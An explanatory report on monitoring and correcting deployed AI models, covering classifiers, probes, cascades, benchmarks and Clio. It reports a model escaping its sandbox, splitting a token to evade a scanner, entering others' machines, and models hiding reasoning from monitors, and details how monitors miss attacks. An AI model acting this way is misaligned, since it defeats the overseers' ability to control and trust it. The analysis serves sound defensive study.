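# How AI developers monitor deployed models, and how far monitoring supports correcting them

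## Correcting AI models after release, and what monitoring must supply

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. They offer them as chatbots and as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than written rules, so developers have to find out what it does by testing it and then by watching it in use, which is called monitoring. If monitoring reveals a fault, the developer can retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, filter its inputs or outputs, or go back to an earlier version (a rollback).

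Iterative deployment is a policy of releasing a model early, to few users or under restrictions, observing what goes wrong, correcting it and then widening access. In an earlier statement of the principle, which thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI contrasts it with the company's older view that very capable AI would arrive in one jump. On that view, people could only practise for the jump, and OpenAI withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. On the newer view, AI improves step by step, and developers learn from each system in use how to make the next one safe. This only works if developers can see the current system's faults while they are still small enough to tolerate.

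OpenAI restated the position in July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which describes a model built to work alone for very long periods and tested in limited use by the company's own staff. In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its sandbox, a walled-off computing environment, blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then posted its results.

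In another session, the model tried to fetch other systems' private solutions from the server that graded them. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them as the program ran, so the scanner could not find the complete token.

OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that checks the whole run of actions and can halt it. Then it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, restored limited access, and observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the following weeks. The method worked here on a small scale and under easy conditions, because the users were employees and OpenAI could switch the model off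 without disappointing customers. The correction did not undo everything the model had done. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record entries cite it.

### What tests before release leave to observe

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that tests before release mostly run in controlled settings. Real use is far more varied. The same prompt can also produce different outputs on different runs, so a model that passes a test once may fail it on another run. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in use.

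The speedrun case adds another reason. OpenAI's existing tests suited models that worked for shorter stretches and stopped at an obstacle. They revealed little about what a model does in the hour after it meets an obstacle, because no earlier model had kept working through that hour. A new ability can bring a new way to fail, which test-writers have to imagine before they can look for it.

Testing before release can miss a rare fault because the sample is too small. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault appears in one response out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 responses has roughly a 10% chance of containing at least one case (1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.095). For a 95% chance, the developer needs about 300,000 responses, and that assumes the test prompts resemble what users ask. A service that answers ten million prompts a day would produce about a hundred cases daily, so users could encounter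 the fault on the first day even after long and careful testing.

Developers still need to test models before release, and OpenAI calls these tests essential. But it claims that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers must also monitor models closely and be able to intervene.

### The five stages of a correction

Removing a fault from a deployed model and confirming that it is gone takes five stages, called the correction cycle. Each stage needs a different kind of information.

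1. Detection needs a signal: a flagged conversation, a complaint, an odd command in an agent's log. One case can be enough.
2. Measurement needs a rate. The usual form is prevalence, how often the behaviour occurs, for example per 100,000 responses. A pile of complaints does not give a rate, since nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported.
3. Diagnosis needs a cause. A transcript, the stored record of a conversation or agent session, shows what the model did. The reason may lie in the training data, in what training rewarded or in the software around the model, and finding it often takes experiments.
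4. Repair needs a means of change, such as retraining, new instructions, a filter or a rollback. Monitoring can contribute examples to train and test on, but it doesn't change the model.
5. Verification needs a before-and-after comparison: the same measurement on comparable use, once before the repair and once after it.

OpenAI's July case covers all five, though unevenly. The company clearly detected the behaviour. It published no measured rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the model broke out of its limits in one session in ten or one in ten thousand. Its diagnosis was partial. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long sessions, which explains some of the behaviour but hardly explains the trick with the token. For the repair, it combined retraining with the new monitor.

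At the verification stage, OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions in the replays than before, and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. The model still attempted such actions, so OpenAI confirmed better containment, which is a weaker result than removal. In one of the low-severity misses, the model logged into other live machines under its owner's account and tried without success to enter other employees' machines, for no good reason. A stricter judge might rate that as more severe. OpenAI also notes that a replay may not reproduce the original misbehaviour, because outputs vary and the reconstruction of the environment is imperfect. A single replay without misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model has been corrected.

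### Monitoring as the sensor of a loop

Monitoring and correcting a deployed model form a feedback loop, like a heating system. In a heating system, a thermometer measures the room, a controller compares the reading with a chosen temperature, and the boiler acts on the difference. Monitoring corresponds to the thermometer, the developer's staff to the controller, and retraining, filters and rollbacks to the boiler. The loop cannot correct problems that monitoring misses, however good the other parts are. Slow monitoring delays every correction, and biased monitoring leads to the wrong corrections while the readings look fine.

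A thermostat comes with a scale and a set point, but AI monitoring still lacks the equivalents. Practitioners at NIST's workshops asked for a baseline for normal performance and "deviation thresholds" beyond which a developer must review or correct a model. One of them said it was unclear what anyone planned to do with the information once a monitor had found an anomaly.

Participants also raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. Here the measure is the monitor, which may alter the model's behaviour. A developer who trains a model until its monitor stops raising alarms may end up with a well-behaved model, or with one whose misbehaviour the monitor no longer detects.

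### Five kinds of trouble

What monitoring has to detect depends on what has gone wrong. Misuse means using a model for harm, whether or not the model behaves as designed. The evidence is largely in the user's requests, often spread over several conversations. The developer can respond by blocking the request or closing the account, and may not need to change the model. A model fault is behaviour that the developer did not intend, whoever the user is. The two can coincide, as when someone tricks a model into giving help that its training should have made it refuse. Closing that person's account addresses the misuse, but other users can still trigger the fault.

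Common and rare model faults are hard to monitor for different reasons. A modest random sample of conversations will contain cases of a common fault, such as the excessive flattery that OpenAI found in its model GPT-4o after release. The difficulty is recognising the behaviour as a fault and deciding how much of it is too much. Rare faults are easy to recognise, but a random sample will probably contain no cases. The developer must therefore search nearly all conversations with an automatic detector, and when true cases are that scarce, even a good detector flags mostly harmless conversations.

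Value drift is a gradual change after release in what a model or a running AI system tends to favour or do. It can enter through a series of small updates, or through the notes and memories that a long-running agent accumulates. Developers can't detect it from a single transcript, because each may look acceptable alone, so they need to repeat the same measurement over months. Rao and colleagues list the burden of this long-term tracking among the barriers to monitoring. They also describe data drift, which is easy to confuse with value drift because a measured rate can change when users start asking different things, even if the model stays the same.

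Concealed faults are those a model hides from whoever is monitoring it. Rao and colleagues cite research on models that might appear cooperative when observed and pursue other goals when the risk of detection is low. OpenAI's model with the split token concealed its fault only partly. It hid the token from the scanner, but it stated what it was doing and why in its comments to the user and in its chain of thought. A chain of thought is the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts, and anyone who read it in this case would have caught the fault.

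That may not last. Mills (2026) reports in an Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the most advanced internal models have at times hidden their reasoning entirely or written a cover story to satisfy monitors. Mills doesn't name the sources or say how often this happens. If the sources are right, concealed faults differ from the other four kinds because the record itself is unreliable, and more data won't fix that.

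### NIST's survey of the field

The most systematic inventory of monitoring problems is NIST's report AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026). In the report, "post-deployment" begins once an AI system is in at least partial operation, and "monitoring" means any type of measurement, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. The report excludes measurements of society at large, such as how widely people adopt AI. It distinguishes six categories of monitoring, and the right-hand column below adds which of the five kinds of trouble fall under each.

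| NIST category | What it measures | Kinds of trouble it takes in |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Common and rare model faults, value drift |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | None directly |
| Human factors | Quality and transparency in dealings with people | Model faults such as flattery |
| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Misuse, concealed faults |
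| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and rules | Misuse that breaks the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide effects on human flourishing | Faults whose harm is visible only across many users |

The monitoring categories correspond only loosely to the corrections a developer can make. Rao and colleagues say that the categories overlap, and they designed them to organise discussion, not to guide repairs. Security monitoring, for example, covers both a criminal using a cooperative model and a deceptive model with an innocent user. A developer can ban the criminal but needs to retrain or withdraw the deceptive model.

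According to the report, best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are at an early stage. Participants complained that there were no standards to monitor against, and one asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial tools. A deeper obstacle is the shortage of ground truth, meaning cases with a known correct label. In live use, such labels often come late, are expensive or don't exist. Without them, a developer can count the cases a detector flags but can't calculate its recall, the share of true cases that it flags.

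The paper draws on three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and on 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme. The result is a careful record of what practitioners found hard, but the paper tested no monitoring method. The workshops also took place more than a year before OpenAI described its long-running model, and some gaps may have narrowed since. But agents that work for days produce more for a monitor to review and more chances to miss something, so monitoring has probably not become much easier overall.

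### Release policy in late 2026

Iterative deployment assumes that correction can keep pace with release. A correction that takes two months is little use if the system changes substantially every month. During 2026 governments and developers began to act as if correction might fall behind. In June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Under this arrangement the model is still released in steps, but someone other than the developer decides on the next step. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention has time to catch up.

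Mills reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic go further in private and no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. The report drew on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. Some employees want to keep future frontier models, the most capable of their time, for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

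Anthropic's reply is persuasive, and OpenAI's speedrun case supports it because that model reached the public internet during internal use. Keeping a model inside the company limits misuse by outsiders, but it doesn't fix the model's faults, and the developer has a narrower range of uses in which to notice them. OpenAI has therefore extended its monitoring to internal use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

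At the end of November Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models and delaying the training of its next model. The pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harm, according to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and to improve its alignment (roughly, how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei described the delay as proactive and said that no incident had prompted it.

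Under the release pause, the systems that flag harm must therefore improve before general release resumes. Anthropic has not given up on releasing models. Its existing models remain available, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

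## Classifiers that screen live traffic

Anthropic wants better systems for flagging harm before it resumes general releases. Usage classifiers do much of that flagging. These are models that score prompts or responses for a defined kind of harm, such as help with a biological weapon. They run during the conversation, so they can stop a response before the user has read it. But someone has to identify the harm, write rules for it and gather examples before a classifier can score it.

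### One message through the system

A graduate student might ask GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, why the cells in a respiratory virus experiment keep dying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes the checks such a message would go through.

A fast topical classifier first checks only whether the conversation concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. A question about pasta sauce goes no further in this system, but the classifier passes the student's conversation to a slower model called the safety reasoner.

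Astra may refuse because of its own training. If it starts to answer, OpenAI also screens higher-risk uses with activation classifiers, which read the model's internal states while it writes. If the classifiers detect signs of upcoming harmful content, the system stops sending text to the student and runs a separate check on the content. It then either blocks the response or resumes sending it, in which case the student notices at most a pause.

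The safety reasoner assigns the response to a threat category and blocks it if that category is high-risk. OpenAI restricts help with troubleshooting respiratory virus experiments, so the student may well get no answer, even if the work is legitimate.

Besides blocking content, a developer needs to log flags for each account, because forty odd questions in a week may be a concern even when a single one is not. When an account crosses a threshold, OpenAI may escalate it to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. The consequences range from extra monitoring to a ban. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

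People with legitimate work can apply for looser limits. OpenAI runs such a programme for life-science organisations, and Anthropic offers reduced blocking to security professionals who pass its verification.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to a less capable model, Opus 5. A user whose request is flagged by mistake then gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal, which makes a high rate of false alarms easier to tolerate.

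### Reading the text or reading the model

Most of these checks work on text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic builds its text classifiers. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules about what counts as harmful in a given field, and use it to produce synthetic training examples. They then train a small Claude model on those examples.

An earlier version used separate classifiers for the prompt and the response. The newer exchange classifier reads the response together with the prompt, a batch of words at a time, because a response like "use the second one, but warmer" is unclear without the prompt. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the older pair, but testers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt.

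Another way to build a text classifier is to give a language model the written policy and have it reason about each case. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works like this, so the developer can change the rules by editing the policy. In its technical report on the model, OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can do better. Reasoning through a policy also takes time and computing power, a good reason not to do it for every message.

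An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. The model computes these states anyway for each token (a word or piece of a word) and normally discards them. The simplest design, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of internal numbers at the current token, w and b are the probe's learned weights and bias, and σ converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

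A probe has to score every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If an exchange turns harmful halfway through, ordinary training would also raise the scores on the harmless first half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight in training to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, and average scores over 16 tokens so that a single unusual token doesn't trigger a flag. On about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to extract weapons information, the probe almost matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

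Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker has less control over a model's internal states than over its output. But each probe fits only one model, which is a weakness for monitoring. OpenAI, for example, trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for every model. If the flag rate changes after an update, the developer can't immediately tell whether the model's behaviour has changed or only the probe.

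### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed public account of the difficulties. The researchers built probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They studied only prompts, not responses. Cyber misuse is hard to classify because a request to break into a server and a request to protect it can share most of their words, and both look like ordinary programming.

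Their main problem was that a probe trained on short prompts failed on very long ones. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several code libraries. Training on prompts that long cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit into the processors' memory, so the team wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

The training data combined ordinary user traffic with attack requests that security experts had selected and labelled. It also included harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, and synthetic multi-turn conversations, some of which became malicious. The test data shared no prompts with the training data and included two kinds of material missing from it, near-maximal prompts and several sets of disguised attacks.

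The designs differ mainly in how they combine the scores for each token into one score for the whole prompt. A plain linear probe takes the average, so it misses a short harmful request inside a million harmless tokens because the request barely changes that average. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but the harmless tokens still dilute its score. Using only the highest-scoring token avoids dilution but causes false alarms, because a few of a million harmless tokens will score high by chance. The probe the team selected takes a weighted average within each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

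| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, harmless security prompts | False alarms, very long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 11.41% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.07% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% |
| Attention probe, highest token only | 1.88% | 17.45% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% | 2.70% |
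| Selected probe, windows of ten | 0.7% | 6.71% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 14.09% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

The selected probe solved the length problem, but it still missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to detect attacks in the text, missed about 21% of the rewritten ones.

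Kramár and colleagues sum up each detector's performance in one weighted error rate, which can hide a high miss rate. False alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as misses, because attacks are rare and the team wanted to disturb ordinary users as little as possible. That weighting is sensible for a product, but a detector with an overall error of 2.64% still missed 8.58% of plain, short attacks. They also rank one of their probes above every language model they tested, but in their results table Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lower error than the probe, 2.04% against 2.50%. The more modest claim of comparable accuracy fits the table better. The probes were more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language models.

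Part of the search for better designs ran automatically. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, tried about 2,500 probe designs. It arrived at one similar to the highest-token design, with an error of 2.53%. Google has since put probes of this kind into the public versions of Gemini.

### A cheap detector in front of a costly one

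In staged screening, also called a cascade, a probe that needs almost no compute scores every message, and a model that needs more compute then checks the few that the probe flags.

In the Gemini version, the probe classifies a case on its own when its score is very low or very high, and passes uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues found that passing on about 8% of cases gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

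In Anthropic's version, the probe passes any exchange that scores above a threshold to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights, and the probe never blocks anything alone. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which scores messages without acting on the scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system used 3.5% of the computing that Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers needed.

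The paper compares that 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in an earlier Anthropic study, which slightly overstates the improvement. In the paper's table, the previous generation has a refusal rate of 0.073%, and a two-stage system without probes has a rate of 0.036%. Adding probes made the system more robust and reduced the compute it needed, but barely changed the refusal rate.

OpenAI's first stage sorts traffic by topic, so it sends both harmless biology lessons and dangerous requests to the safety reasoner, which then assesses whether they are harmful. This probably makes the first stage simpler to build, but it leaves the safety reasoner with more traffic to check.

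### The arithmetic of rare harms

When harm is rare, even a good detector flags mostly harmless conversations, and a short formula shows how far this goes. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, depends on the prevalence P, the recall R and the false-positive rate F:

precision = (P × R) / (P × R + (1 − P) × F)

The first term is the share of all traffic that the detector flags correctly, and the second term in the denominator is the share it flags by mistake.

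Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and one in 100,000, or 1,000 a day, is harmful. A lightweight detector with a recall of 95% flags 950 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 100,000 harmless conversations, so its precision is just under 1%. Halving the misses would add only 25 true flags a day, while halving the false-positive rate would remove about 50,000 false ones.

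A second detector that uses more compute can check only the flagged conversations. If it has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it confirms about 855 of the 950 true flags and about 1,000 of the 100,000 false ones, raising precision to 46%. At five minutes per case, human review would require over 1,000 full-time reviewers with the first detector alone, but about 20 with both. However, the system would miss 145 harmful conversations a day instead of 50.

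These figures hold only if the two detectors err independently, but in practice a harmless conversation that trips the first detector is usually more likely than others to trip the second. For example, a nurse's question about a lethal dose is likely to trip almost any detector. If the second detector ran on all traffic, it would wrongly flag about a million conversations. In the worst case, these would include all 100,000 that the first detector wrongly flagged, so the second stage would remove no false flags and precision would fall back to about 1%. Even if the second detector confirmed only one in five of those false flags, 20,000 would remain and precision would be about 4%.

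Errors shared by both detectors put a cascade's precision at far more risk than its recall, because they hardly change the number of true flags. If the second detector misses 100 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, both detectors flag between 850 and 900, depending on how many of those 100 the first detector also misses.

Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that combining different kinds of detector helps. The scores of their probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two text classifiers, and the mixed pair stopped more attacks. But they measured agreement on attempted attacks, which doesn't show how often a probe and a text classifier both flag the same legitimate user, such as a nurse, and precision depends on that.

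At the live refusal rate of 0.05%, 100 million conversations a day would produce 50,000 refusals. If 1,000 of those conversations were harmful, as assumed here, precision could not exceed 2% even if the system caught them all. Nobody outside the companies knows the real prevalence, and it may be higher. Still, it would be foolish for a developer to ban an account on one such flag, whereas briefly pausing a response to recheck it does little harm.

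### Recall and false alarms in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, published in the summer of 2026, reports that the company's two-tier monitor had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on a deliberately difficult test set. The monitor therefore missed about one in five of the cybersecurity cases it should have caught. The set combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples. Recall would presumably be higher on easier cases.

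The card also gives recall separately for prompts and for responses, which helps show whether the two checks miss the same cases. For cybersecurity, the monitor missed 25.1% of cases at the prompt and 20.2% at the response. If the two checks failed independently, about 5% of cases would get past both, but the published figure is 19.4%. Assuming that OpenAI computed all three figures on the same cases, nearly every case that the response check missed had also got past the prompt check. The overlap was smaller in biology, where 5.2% of cases got past both checks and independence would predict 1.3%.

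OpenAI's table has no false-positive rate, so outsiders can't calculate precision from it. A test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gives a partial substitute. It covered the model together with its safeguards and counted evasive answers as refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra's configuration refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. Astra's configuration also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless biology questions, up from 1%, which is a serious drawback if many users are biologists.

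Recall on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to how well a classifier will stop a determined attacker. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found general ways around GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. The institute's testers had more insight into the safeguards than a real attacker would. OpenAI worked to fix the specific weaknesses they reported, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Developers also pay bounties to outsiders who find such weaknesses.

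Anthropic describes this trade-off using the term "safety margin", meaning the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway. A wider margin makes the classifiers more likely to catch harmful requests but also causes more false alarms. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and at launch it blocked almost all biology questions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to the weaker model.

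That means a fallback could occur in almost one session in twenty, compared with one query in 2,000 for the classifier on Sonnet 4.5. Sessions and queries are different units, and Fable's classifiers cover more subjects, but most of the gap probably comes from where Anthropic set the threshold. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model's abilities had grown, and said it would continue to block some harmless uses.

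### Flagging requests that the model refuses

A classifier may also judge the user correctly but misjudge the model. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) examined this with about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, the user spread a harmful goal over a series of innocent-looking requests. In others, the harmful instruction came from material the agent read, such as an email (prompt injection). The University of Oxford team tested 17 monitor configurations, mostly language models that rated how suspicious each step was from 1 to 10.

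The monitor's performance depended heavily on what it was told to judge. The measure was AUC, the chance that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random harmless one. When the monitor read the whole conversation and judged the intent behind the tasks, it scored 0.96 on cases where the user was the source of the harm, but 0.52 on prompt injection, about the same as random guessing. When told to judge the agent's latest action instead, it scored 0.95 and 0.99 respectively.

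The team also checked whether the first flag came at a useful time, meaning after the agent had first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that achieved the harmful goal. When the harm was spread over a series of requests, even the best monitor's first flag was timed usefully in only about half of the harmful transcripts. Most of the other first flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves.

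To create the refusal transcripts, Pramod and colleagues copied harmful transcripts up to the point where the agent first committed to harm, then had the agent refuse. The monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts when run on most of the models tested. The monitor that judged intent gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of 8 or 9 out of 10 on nearly every model. In a live service, such a monitor would interrupt many users whose requests the model was about to refuse anyway, or send their conversations to a reviewer.

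Whether flagging a correct refusal is an error depends on the purpose of the monitoring. Pramod and colleagues count it as one because the agent did nothing harmful. An investigator looking for misuse might disagree, since somebody who asks for help with an attack is of interest whether or not the model gives it. But the flag is misleading for a developer looking for faults in the model, because a count of flags would include correct refusals along with harmful answers.

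The benchmark has limits. One model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tools, and other language models marked where the harm began. When two models marked the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same step 67.5% of the time. The team allowed the monitors a false-positive rate of up to 10%, which is 100 times the rate in the worked example. At 10%, screening 100 million daily conversations would produce about ten million false flags. Pramod and colleagues warn against taking the AUC figures as a sign that these monitors are ready to control real traffic.

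### Which stages of a correction classifiers serve

Classifiers are strongest at detection, provided that someone has already defined the harm. A probe can react in the middle of a sentence, and on the traffic it covers it never gets tired or takes a sample. (Some traffic runs without any classifier.)

Classifiers also let a developer correct a deployed system quickly, because adding a filter or changing its threshold does not require retraining the main model. For Fable 5, Anthropic staff spent "several weeks" in the summer of 2026 rewriting the biology classifier's rules, consulting experts, producing new training data, retraining the classifier and checking it. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no recall figures from before and after the change, so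 outsiders cannot check whether the classifier now misses more of that content.

The fault in that case was in the classifier itself. When the fault is in the main model, a filter can block the harmful answer but doesn't correct the model, which can still produce that answer wherever the filter is absent or fails.

Classifiers are poor at measuring how common harmful conversations are. In the worked example, suppose the lightweight detector's false-positive rate drifts from 0.1% to 0.105%, perhaps because more students ask about toxins before exams. That adds 5,000 flags a day. A developer who still assumed the old rate would conclude that harmful conversations had become six times as common. Staff can guard against this error by reading a random sample of the flags to estimate the detector's precision directly. They still wouldn't know its recall, because they lack labelled cases.

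The same weakness affects verification, since data drift or a less sensitive probe can lower the number of flags as easily as an improvement in the model. A flagged transcript gives the developer an example to study when diagnosing a problem, but the classifier's score does not indicate the cause.

Classifiers mostly miss faults that developers haven't already identified. OpenAI's topical classifier flags content about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a reply that flatters a user about a bad business plan never reaches the safety reasoner. A developer could train a classifier to detect flattery, but only after noticing that the model flatters people and deciding how much is too much. To find such a fault, someone has to look through conversations without a fixed list of harms.

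## Analysing conversations in aggregate while protecting privacy

Looking through conversations without a fixed list of harms to check for is difficult because users send millions of messages a day, more than staff could read, and many contain things people would not want a stranger at an AI company to see. In December 2024 Anthropic published Clio, a system meant to get around both problems (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Anthropic's model Claude reads the conversations and sorts them into groups, so that most staff see only descriptions of the groups. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, but most papers still call it Clio.

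### From a conversation to a cluster

One of the paper's examples comes from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. A user asks for a social media caption for a clip about why small local businesses should use video marketing.

Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, called facets. Ordinary code computes some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, Clio prompts a small, cheap model with a fixed question about each conversation, such as what the user's overall request is. In this case the output is that the user wants a caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses, which already omits the word "video".

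An embedding model then turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm divides these lists into k clusters. It places k centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖eᵢ − cᵢ‖²

Here eᵢ is the list of numbers for conversation i and cᵢ is the centre nearest to it. There can be many thousands of clusters. Anthropic keeps the exact numbers secret because they would reveal how much coordinated activity someone could run before it formed its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say that conversations form a continuum more than separate groups, so the boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary.

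A larger model names and describes each cluster after reading 50 random summaries from inside it and, for contrast, 50 from just outside. The caption request falls in the cluster named "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". Claude then groups the clusters under broader headings, and groups those headings in turn, until there are few enough to scan.

Analysts explore the clusters as a map or a tree, and can colour them by another facet, such as language or the share of requests that Claude refused. They can thus find possible faults they had not suspected, such as many refusals in a cluster of harmless requests.

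### Accuracy and cost

To test Clio, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attributed the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which probably also lowered the quality of the test conversations, and partly to overlapping categories. The drop matters because harmful conversations are the ones a safety team most needs to sort correctly.

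Both figures probably overstate Clio's performance somewhat, because the researchers gave it the correct list of top-level topics for this test, whereas in normal use it has to come up with its own. But Clio also did well in checks on real conversations. Human reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for the small model that reads each one. At that price, the imaginary service used earlier to illustrate rare harms would spend about $49,000 a day to analyse all 100 million of its daily conversations. The estimate assumes conversations of about 1,000 tokens, so long agent sessions would cost much more.

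### Four privacy layers without a guarantee

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly. It includes anything that could identify a person or a small group, such as a business with 15 staff. Clio has four layers of protection against releasing it:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out identifying details and all proper nouns.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
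3. The model that describes the clusters has instructions to leave out private information too.
4. An auditing model rates each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those rated 1 or 2.

Anthropic measured the effect on a sample of 5,000 conversations, though a table in the same paper gives the sample size as 25,000. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. No cluster description scored below 4.

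The auditing model produced those scores. Anthropic had tested it on 1,237 examples, and it was right on 98% of them. But the researchers made the examples containing private information by inserting invented personal details into descriptions that had none. This is a better test of whether the model detects names and addresses than of whether it detects combinations of ordinary facts that identify one person.

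The paper offers no formal guarantee, meaning a mathematical limit on what the output can reveal about anyone. Tamkin and colleagues explain that such limits are difficult to apply to rich written descriptions. They rely instead on several imperfect layers of protection, and concede that these might fail together, as two classifiers in a cascade might.

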